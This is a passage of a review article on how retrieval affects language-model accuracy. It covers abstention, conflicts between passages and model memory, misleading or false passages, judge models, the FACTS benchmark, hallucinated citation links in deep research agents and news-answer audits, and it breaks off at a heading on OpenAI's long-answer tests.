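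Retrieval also made models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some decrease is desirable, since passages that answer a question should lead to more answers. The more worrying result is that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly when the passages were insufficient, as Rashtchian and Juan report. They suggest that any added text makes the model more confident. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient passages, which may have been harder.

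Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. On larger sets of questions, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of those with insufficient passages. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passages supplied one fact and the model recalled the rest. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate, and had the system abstain when the two together predicted an error. This raised accuracy on the questions the system still answered by up to 10%. The agentic search system that Rashtchian and Juan described in 2026 also checks for sufficiency.

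Training a model to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on 2,000 examples, 400 of which paired insufficient passages with the answer "I don't know". On multi-step questions, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after this training, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. When all 2,000 examples had ordinary answers, the model never abstained, so the 400 examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the other 1,600.

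These models are now old. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) also found that a model fabricated answers when given insufficient passages, but it again tested Gemini 1.5 Pro. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that grades evidence on five levels. Models tested on it answered too often when the evidence conflicted.

Other recent experiments found the opposite problem. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages. When it received three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from them, it abstained on all 147 questions. For example, it answered without passages that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but replied that it did not have enough information when the retrieved passages lacked the answer.

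*MuninAI* (2026) reports a similar result for a research assistant. With a fixed set of retrieved abstracts, the model stopped without giving a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. All three models tested did worse with the abstracts than with no documents.

The instruction probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Joren and colleagues. A model told to answer only from the passages is right to abstain if they lack the answer. That rule suits a company chatbot that should quote only the staff handbook, but it is a poor one for a general assistant, because when a search fails, the model must abstain even if it could have recalled the answer.

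### Passages that contradict the model's memory

A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied evidence contradicts what a model recalls. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term when passages contradict each other, or when a model's answer changes with the wording of the question.

To test how a model handles a conflict between a passage and its memory, researchers first ask it a question without any documents. They then replace the true answer in a passage with a different one and ask again with the altered passage in the input. The second answer shows whether the model followed the passage. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) did this with 1,294 questions, changing the answers by different amounts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The reference page gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o recalled 20 mg.

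| Dose in the passage | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The correct page fixed the model's mistake, but a page with a plausible error replaced it with a more dangerous one.

When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o followed the false passage 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the passage was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus resisted false passages better without rejecting more true ones. Models were generally less likely to follow a passage if its answer was far from their own, or if they had given their own answer a high probability.

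Newer models still follow a single document very readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one sentence with a false answer before each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4% of the time. When the models first answered from memory and then received the contradicting sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second version, models kept their answers more often when the fact concerned a well-known subject. The test included obscure questions whether or not a model knew the answer, so in some cases the false sentence did not conflict with anything the model knew.

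The wording of the task also made a large difference to how often models followed the document. Models instructed to answer only from the document did so almost every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the apparent disagreement between two earlier studies to the quality of their passages. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Longpre's team swapped a single name, which left details in the passage that still fitted the original answer. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer. This explanation is plausible, but the models also changed a great deal in those three years.

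A passage can also mislead a model without containing any error. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion weights on 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what the minimum wage in California was on 1 January 2015. For this question, one passage gave the true figure for 2016, and another gave the 2016 figure as if it applied to 2015. The results counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage. False passages changed 75.4% of these answers to the wrong answer they supported. True passages about the wrong year, place or person changed 29.3%.

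Part of the problem is that models can fail to detect that a true passage does not apply to the question. When Wang and colleagues asked directly whether the passage applied, models answered correctly that it did not in 62.4% of cases. In 20.3% of those cases, they still chose the misleading answer when they had to answer the question itself. Telling models to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, but mainly by making them abstain. It also reduced accuracy when the correct passage was present.

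"Always trust the document" and "always trust memory" both fail because the better choice depends on the fact and the source. Let *d* be the chance that the document is right and *m* the chance that the model's memory is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the document is

*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *d*)]

With invented values, the formula gives:

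| Case | *d* | *m* | Chance that the document is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact, ordinary website | 0.90 | 0.30 | 95% |
| Famous fact, ordinary website | 0.90 | 0.95 | 32% |
| Famous fact, careful reference work | 0.99 | 0.95 | 84% |

A model should therefore follow the ordinary website on the obscure fact but not on the famous one. However, a system rarely has the values of *d* or *m*. The model's confidence can help estimate *m*, but that confidence may be high for a fact that has changed since training, such as who holds a political office. Errors may also not be independent, since the model may have learned a mistake from the same website that the search returns.

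Most swap tests cannot show this because the altered document is always wrong, so a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score. Wu, Wu and Zou avoided this problem by including questions where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong.

Learned associations can also override what the user has plainly stated. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The questions contained all the information the models needed, and no false document misled them.

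### Passages that are false

In 2024, Google's AI summaries recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Wu, Wu and Zou presume the search had returned mistaken or satirical pages. A summary can represent such a page accurately and still give bad advice, because evidential grounding passes on the source's errors.

As with the leaflet, a test of groundedness would miss such errors. The hypothetical retrieval system answered 80% of questions correctly, 76% from the right passage and 4% without it. If a tenth of those passages gave a false answer and the model always repeated it, accuracy would fall to 72.4% (0.76 × 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.724).

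Checking whether the evidence is sufficient does not help either, since a false passage can be sufficient to answer the question. Instructing the model to abstain has the same weakness. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on questions with five passages each. In the misleading condition, one passage contained a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four contained no answer. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Abstaining in the second case requires the model to reject a passage that appears to answer the question.

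When Wang and colleagues gave models the correct passage along with the false one, the models chose the false answer 21.0% of the time, down from 75.4%. That rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. A search engine that ranks a false page first could therefore mislead a model even if the correct page is also in the results. These were fairly small models answering without written reasoning, so stronger models may compare the passages more carefully.

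Extra sources help only if they do not share the same error. Two travel sites that copied the leaflet would both give 1931, and their agreement would make the date look more reliable than it is. Anyone who can alter the documents a system searches can exploit its reliance on them.

### Training models to rely on evidence

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent conflicts between retrieved evidence and a model's memory by training models that remember very few facts. Before training, a program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things with placeholders such as "PERSON184", but left dates and numbers in the text. A name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents. The models could therefore learn how sentences about birthplaces work, but not where Barack Obama was born.

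When someone asks such a model a question, the program replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages with placeholders. The model answers using the placeholders, and the program then restores the names.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models of the same design on equal amounts of data, one on ordinary text and the other on the altered text. They then fine-tuned both on each task. The table gives results for a pair of 1.7-billion-weight models trained on 10 billion tokens. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, TriviaQA of quiz questions, and FEVER of claims to check.

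| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts without documents (LAMA) | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA with retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER with retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |

With retrieval, the knowledgeless model scored 26%, 20% and 6% higher than the ordinary model. It also abstained more often, for instance on 19% of the Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model. In a separate test where both models could decide when to search, 13.2% of the knowledgeless model's answers to the Natural Questions were unsupported, compared with 21.5% of the ordinary model's, perhaps partly because the knowledgeless model searched more often.

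Much of the benefit came with a loss of recall. In an experiment with less training data, replacing half of the names cut closed-book accuracy from 34.1% to 20.9% but only slightly raised the average score on tasks with evidence, from 43.1 to 44.5. Replacing three quarters of them cut closed-book accuracy to 9.0% and raised the score with evidence to 47.3. Replacing all of them cut accuracy to 2.9% and raised the score to 48.1.

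Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a model like this has little stored knowledge to use when a search fails. It also cannot use its memory to identify a false source. An ordinary model may have learned that the Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and so detect the leaflet's error, but a knowledgeless model receives only a placeholder for the bridge's name. The largest training run used 20 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the benefits would persist with the trillions used to train large models.

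Training can also make a model less faithful to its evidence. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. A second version received further training on finance questions and calculations. They asked the original model and both fine-tuned versions to summarise 240 financial texts. Half the texts contained no absolute amounts, although some contained percentages. A program flagged summaries containing sums of money that it could not match to the source.

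| Model | Flagged when the text had no amounts | Flagged when the text had amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 14 of 120 (11.7%) |
| Fine-tuned on financial writing | 116 of 120 (96.7%) | 83 of 120 (69.2%) |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |

One source text said that a company's data centre revenue had grown by 142% but gave no sums of money. The original model reported this correctly. The model fine-tuned on financial writing reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million. It repeated some figures across unrelated texts, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of its summaries. It seems to have learned what a financial summary usually contains and to have added it whether or not it was in the source.

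Supplying real figures helped this model only partly, so retrieval alone would probably not have fixed it. Figures did not help the version with extra training at all, but that version had also learned from 3,500 examples instead of 1,000. To separate the two changes, Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and the program flagged 64.6% of its summaries. This suggests that the calculations and questions caused the harm, rather than the larger number of examples. The comparison is weak, though, because the model trained only on financial writing often repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit.

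The results are most reliable for texts without amounts, because any sum of money in those summaries must have come from outside the text. The program made more mistakes on texts with amounts. That group contained 40 real company filings and 80 synthetic texts. All 14 of the original model's flagged summaries came from the filings, and Li and Liu attribute the flags to correct figures in a format that the program failed to match.

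The study covers one small model, one task and a narrow set of training examples, so it does not show that fine-tuning generally makes models ignore evidence. The effect probably depends on whether a model needs the surrounding text to do well in training. Cohen and colleagues' models had to use that text because the placeholders carried no facts, whereas a model trained on similar financial summaries can do well by repeating typical phrases and figures. Li and Liu recommend testing a fine-tuned model on documents without figures before using it. A test in which every document contains the expected figures could miss much of the problem.

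## Whether sources support the claims that cite them

A program can catch an invented sum of money by checking whether the figure appears in the source, as Li and Liu's program did. Most claims are harder to check because a source may support them in different words. Researchers therefore use judge models to assess whether a given source supports a given claim.

### Checking one claim at a time

To measure support, a program or model first splits an answer into individual claims and discards remarks such as "Great question!" It then fetches the pages the answer cites, and a judge model compares each claim with each page.

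Suppose a model tells a visitor to Sydney: "The Harbour Bridge opened on 19 March 1932 (museum). Workers had completed the deck in June 1931 (leaflet). The bridge has a footpath on its eastern side (leaflet), and 9,000 people walk across it every day (museum)." The leaflet wrongly gives 1931 as the opening year. It mentions the footpath but not the deck, and neither source says how many people walk across. The judge should produce this table:

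| Claim | Source cited | Museum's page supports it | Leaflet supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened on 19 March 1932 | Museum | Yes | No |
| Workers completed the deck in June 1931 | Leaflet | Yes | No |
| There is a footpath on the eastern side | Leaflet | No | Yes |
| 9,000 people walk across every day | Museum | No | No |

The claim about the deck has support, but the answer cites the wrong source for it. The claim about walkers has no support. *HALLUHARD* would count both as content failures rather than reference failures, in which the cited source does not exist or the answer misidentifies it.

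Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, calculate several figures from a table like this one:

- Unsupported statements are the share of relevant claims that none of the listed sources supports, here 1/4.
- Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the claim, here 2/4.
- Citation thoroughness is the number of accurate citations divided by the number of "yes" entries in the table, here 2/3.

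Looking at only one of these figures can mislead. If the model deleted every citation except the museum's for the opening date, citation accuracy would rise to 100%, although a quarter of the claims would still have no support. The figures also don't measure whether the claims are true. If the answer had copied the leaflet's opening year of 1931 and cited the leaflet, that claim would have counted as supported.

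Some stricter tests fail a whole answer if any claim lacks support. Long answers do badly on these tests even when most of their claims are supported. If each of ten claims independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the whole answer has about a 60% chance of passing.

### How the measurement can go wrong

A judge that receives only part of a source can decide wrongly. A search engine's snippet might include the fact that a court allowed a late claim but omit the next sentence on the page, which says that a higher court reversed the decision. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave their judge only 5,000 characters of each page when it decided whether the page was on the right topic. That is usually enough to identify a topic, but could easily leave out a particular date. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the cited pages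 at all, mostly because of paywalls or dead links, and left them out of the calculations that needed the text.

It is also not always clear which claims a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues assumed that a citation at the end of a passage applied to every uncited sentence before it. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the earlier ones would count against the model.

Checking only whether sources support claims favours vague ones. A source is more likely to support "Many people walk across the bridge" than "9,000 people walk across it every day", but the first claim is less useful. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a request to summarise the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed report. A reply that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges would be fully supported but nearly worthless. To prevent models from scoring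 well this way, the test also uses judge models to check whether each answer properly addresses the request, and fails those that do not. This removes the emptiest answers, but an answer with few details still has fewer chances to fail than a detailed one.

The judges themselves make many mistakes. The FACTS researchers compared judge models with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people had rated 252 as grounded and 68 as not. The published precision and recall figures imply the following counts for the two judges they chose:

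| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly failed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 78.8% |

A judge that passed every answer would agree with people more often than either model, but it would catch no ungrounded answers. The researchers therefore chose judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100.

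If the judges made these errors at the same rates on the real test, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%, because that is the average share of grounded answers that the two judges pass. A score of 69% therefore does not mean that 31% of a model's answers contained unsupported claims.

Other judge models have done better on easier material. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its checker was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER and 87.3% on a test of scientific claims. On long web pages, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.62 between their judge and human annotators across 100 checks. Judge models also tend to favour their own output, so the FACTS researchers used judges from two companies.

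### The FACTS suite

Google DeepMind launched the FACTS suite in December 2025 to test whether models are accurate in four situations. It released 3,513 of the questions (Google DeepMind, 2025). Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions, runs the tests and keeps the rest of the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on all the answers.

In the grounding part, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens with instructions to answer only from it. The tasks include summarising a medical study and explaining how a window-cleaning robot works. An answer passes if it addresses the request and contains no unsupported claim.

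The multimodal part consists of questions about images. People wrote a list of facts for each image and marked the essential ones. To pass, an answer must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One model's detailed description of a mural covered all the essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was white instead of black.

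The parametric part is a closed-book test of 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, such as who played the harmonica in the theme from *The Rockford Files*. The search part has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. Most of these questions need several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average at launch (68.8%), but its predecessor did better on grounding. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, listed the leaders on three of the parts in March 2026, and Doroshenko named the leader on images.

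| Part | Gemini 3 Pro at launch | Best model at launch | Leader in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 69.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% | GPT-5.2, 76.2% |
| Multimodal | 46.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Parametric | 76.4% | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 78.9% |
| Search | 83.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 85.6% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the table shows results from early 2026. The judges' error rates imply that a perfect model would score 78% on grounding, and the best score was already close to that. Further progress on grounding may therefore be hard to detect without better judges.

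The multimodal scores are low partly because an answer has to meet two conditions. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%, but did both in only 46.1%.

### Why the FACTS scores do not show the effect of search

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on the parametric part and 73.2% on the search part. This doesn't necessarily mean that search more than doubled its accuracy, but Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* draws this kind of conclusion, stating that all models do significantly better when they can search the web.

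The two parts use different questions, selected in different ways. For the parametric part, the researchers kept only questions that five open models all answered wrongly from memory. For the search part, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Without search, a model might score much lower on the search questions than on the parametric ones, and the gap between the two parts would then understate the benefit of search.

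Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% on the parametric part and 63.9% on the search part. The search questions were probably harder to answer from memory, so the small difference between the scores likely understates how much search helped.

To measure the effect of search, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off. The FACTS researchers did this for one set of two-step questions while building the test. The Gemini models then available answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. This comparison is fairer, but it covers older models and one kind of question.

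### Whether the cited pages exist

A cited web address can support a claim only if it leads to a page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to 100 research questions. Two of the ten were "deep research" agents, which search many times and write a long report with citations.

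A program requested each address. If the request failed, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. Rao and colleagues counted an address as hallucinated if it did not work and had no archived copy.

Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work, depending on the model, and between 3% and 13% also had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues call the second range a conservative lower bound. But the archive does not contain every page that ever existed, so some of these addresses may have been real, which would make the range too high rather than too low.

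The two deep research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Most of the difference came from Gemini's agent, which had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the models with ordinary search. The design of an agent may therefore matter more than how much it searches. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, although they could not check this.

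Four OpenAI search models differed in that none of their broken addresses had an archived copy. A search engine returning old results would produce at least some links to pages that once existed, so these models may have generated the addresses instead of copying them from search results. However, each model supplied only about 300 to 400 addresses.

In a separate test of three newer models with questions from 32 fields, the share of broken links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was highest in medicine, at 17.4%.

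### Whether working links support the claims

Onweller and colleagues went further and compared the cited pages with the claims. They had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
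|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The pages cited in GPT-5.4's reports often do not contain the facts they are cited for. A reader would have to look for the particular fact to notice this, because almost all the links work and skimming the pages reveals few problems.

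Onweller and colleagues call the last measure "factual accuracy", but it measures groundedness. A claim fails if the cited page contradicts it, if the page does not mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. Some failed claims are presumably true, and another page may support them.

They then limited two of the models to different numbers of tool calls and measured how often the cited pages supported the claims:

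| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points as the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, while the links remained just as likely to work and be relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with many sources mixes up which fact came from which page.

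That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. A model that has searched more may make more specific claims, which are harder to support. It may also write longer passages with a single citation at the end, and the rule for assigning citations would then apply that citation to more sentences. To separate these causes, researchers could give a model a fixed list of claims to source and vary only the number of searches.

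The result is also compatible with the finding that agentic search makes answers more accurate. An agent that keeps searching may find the right answer to a hard question more often but still cite the wrong pages for many details in its report.

### Unsupported and one-sided answers

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested public search engines and research agents in August 2025. They asked 303 questions, including 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The other 168 were about public debates and assumed one side was right, for example by asking why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They called an answer to a debate question one-sided unless it included points both for and against.

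| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| Bing, web search | 23.1% | 65.8% | 48.7% |
| Perplexity, web search | 31.6% | 49.0% | 83.4% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research agent averaged about six citations per answer, and 58% of them were accurate, so its sources must have supported about three statements per answer. Yet the 97.5% figure implies that they supported almost none of its roughly seven relevant statements. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table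 and 40.3% in the text. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the general finding that many statements lacked support agrees with Onweller and colleagues' results.

Checking claims against their sources cannot detect one-sidedness. An answer could list five accurate, well-sourced disadvantages of solar power and leave out every advantage. In an example from the study, GPT-5's research agent received two versions of a debate question that assumed opposite conclusions, and it gave one-sided answers to both. A person who asks a leading question may receive a report that supports the assumption, with a real source for every claim.

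### Errors made during the research

Most audits examine only the final report. Zhan and colleagues also examined the plans and intermediate summaries that research agents showed in their web interfaces. They built their test, DeepHalluBench, from 100 questions that either had no answer or had led other agents to make many errors, so the error rates they found are probably higher than in ordinary use.

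They first compared each claim in a report with the page it cited. If that page did not support the claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved. If another page supported it, they counted the claim as misattributed, like the one about the bridge's deck. Otherwise they counted it as fabricated, like the number of walkers.

Fabricated claims ranged from 9.8% of the total for Perplexity's agent to 15.1% for Grok's. Misattributed claims made up 7.5% for OpenAI's agent and 21.4% for one from Salesforce. Salesforce's agent fabricated relatively few claims, so changing the citations could in principle correct many of its errors.

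Early errors sometimes led to later ones. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that triggered others occurred in the first third of the research. For instance, an agent might invent the name of a company's founder in its first summary and then search for that person's other companies. Such planning errors were rare, with 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps relying on an earlier fabrication, depending on the agent.

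More often, agents failed to use good evidence they had found. They relied heavily on pages from early searches and used later pages less, even when the later ones were more relevant. They were also more likely to ignore information that appeared in a few passages than equally relevant information that appeared in many. An agent could therefore miss a correction on one page if a dozen others repeat the original mistake.

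Zhan and colleagues also changed details in 25 questions so that they had no correct answer. Google's agent rejected none of them. Salesforce's agent rejected 80%, but it correctly answered none of the 25 questions that did have answers. OpenAI's agent rejected 28% of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered 28% of the answerable ones.

### Tests of news answers

News is difficult for these systems because the facts are often too recent for a model to have learned in training. In CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The researchers gave every tool an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tool had to give the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

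AI search engines gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time when tested on finding and identifying news sources, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The test did not measure how often the tools misreport the news itself.

Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested complete answers to news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU (2025) reported in its announcement that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than twice the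 rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

Across all four assistants, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had problems with sourcing. An answer could count toward the 45% only because it failed to give a source, so the figure is not a rate of false answers. In their full report, the EBU and BBC note some improvement since an earlier BBC study, although the two sets of results are not directly comparable. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the same figures in its coverage of an EBU event.

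Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC News stories on the day the stories appeared. The questions came from six regional services, including those in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The best chatbots answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy was 11–13% lower when they had to write their own answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) adds that accuracy varied greatly between regions and that the chatbots did poorly on flawed questions.

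Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a less favourable result from the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Both results could be right, because Suzgun and colleagues asked for single facts, while an answer about an election may contain many claims, and an error in any of them counts against the whole answer.

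NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use, testing both with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. The stories were already known to be false, and fact-checkers may have written about them, so the test may not predict how chatbots handle a new false story.

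### Ways to improve support

Broken links are the easiest problem to fix because a program can detect them without understanding the text. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests a link and looks for an archived copy. The models answered 435 questions and could replace any link the tool flagged.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
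| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The reductions range from about sixfold to 79-fold, though the remaining rates may be slightly too low. In another breakdown, Rao and colleagues classify 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably hallucinated, more than the 0.6% they count as broken. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked automated visits. When they opened a sample of those links in a real browser, 89% led to a live page or one that existed but blocked access.

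The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, kept suggesting addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were broken.

Rao and colleagues did not measure whether the new links supported the claims better. A model could replace a dead link with a live page that is on the same topic but doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that most unsupported claims already had working links, so this tool would leave most of them unsupported.

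Another approach is to have the model first copy the relevant sentences from the sources and then write each claim from one of those quotations. In the bridge example, it would find no sentence to copy for the number of walkers and should leave that claim out. A program can prevent invented quotations by checking that each one appears word for word in the source. This check does not detect whether a claim goes beyond its quotation, or whether the next sentence in the source changes the quotation's meaning.

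Some systems instead write the answer first and then search for sources to cite. Onweller and colleagues note that earlier research found a trade-off between how many claims received a citation and how many citations were correct. They do not report how much either method improves support, so the improvement can't be compared with the gains from checking links.

A second verification pass, based on Zhan and colleagues' two rounds of checking, could correct some errors after the model has written its answer. If another retrieved page supports a misattributed claim, the system would change the citation. If no page does, it would delete the claim or search again. In the bridge answer, it would cite the museum's page for the claim about the deck and delete the claim about walkers, which would raise citation accuracy from 50% to 100% and leave no unsupported claims.

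That result assumes a perfect judge, and Zhan and colleagues used the procedure to measure errors, not to test whether it improved reports. The FACTS figures suggest that if a system used an imperfect judge, GPT-5, to discard ungrounded answers, it would remove about two thirds of them but also more than a quarter of the grounded ones. Checking single claims should be easier than judging a whole long answer, so a claim-by-claim pass would probably lose less grounded material. Sending failed claims back for another search, instead of deleting them at once, would also give the system a chance to keep the true ones.

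## Fabrication rates with and without search

Checking citations shows how often a model with search misreports its sources, but not whether it would have fabricated more without search. Researchers can measure this only by testing the same model on the same questions with search on and off. The FACTS scores do not provide this comparison.

The prompt and the grading rules have to stay the same too, which is difficult with commercial products. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five models with their makers' search tools and without search. Without search, every model answered in one step and in a fixed format. With search, three of the five first wrote a free-form answer, and a second step converted it to that format. For two of these three, the second step received only the free-form answer, not the question or the options. Some answers could therefore have changed because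 of the conversion rather than the search.

A model with search switched on doesn't always use it. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong from memory and 10% wrong when it searches. If it searches for only half of them, chosen at random, its overall error rate is 25%. That is the error rate a user sees, but it understates how much searching can reduce errors. Researchers should also count abstentions separately, since Joren and colleagues found that models abstain less when they have documents.

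### OpenAI's tests of long answers

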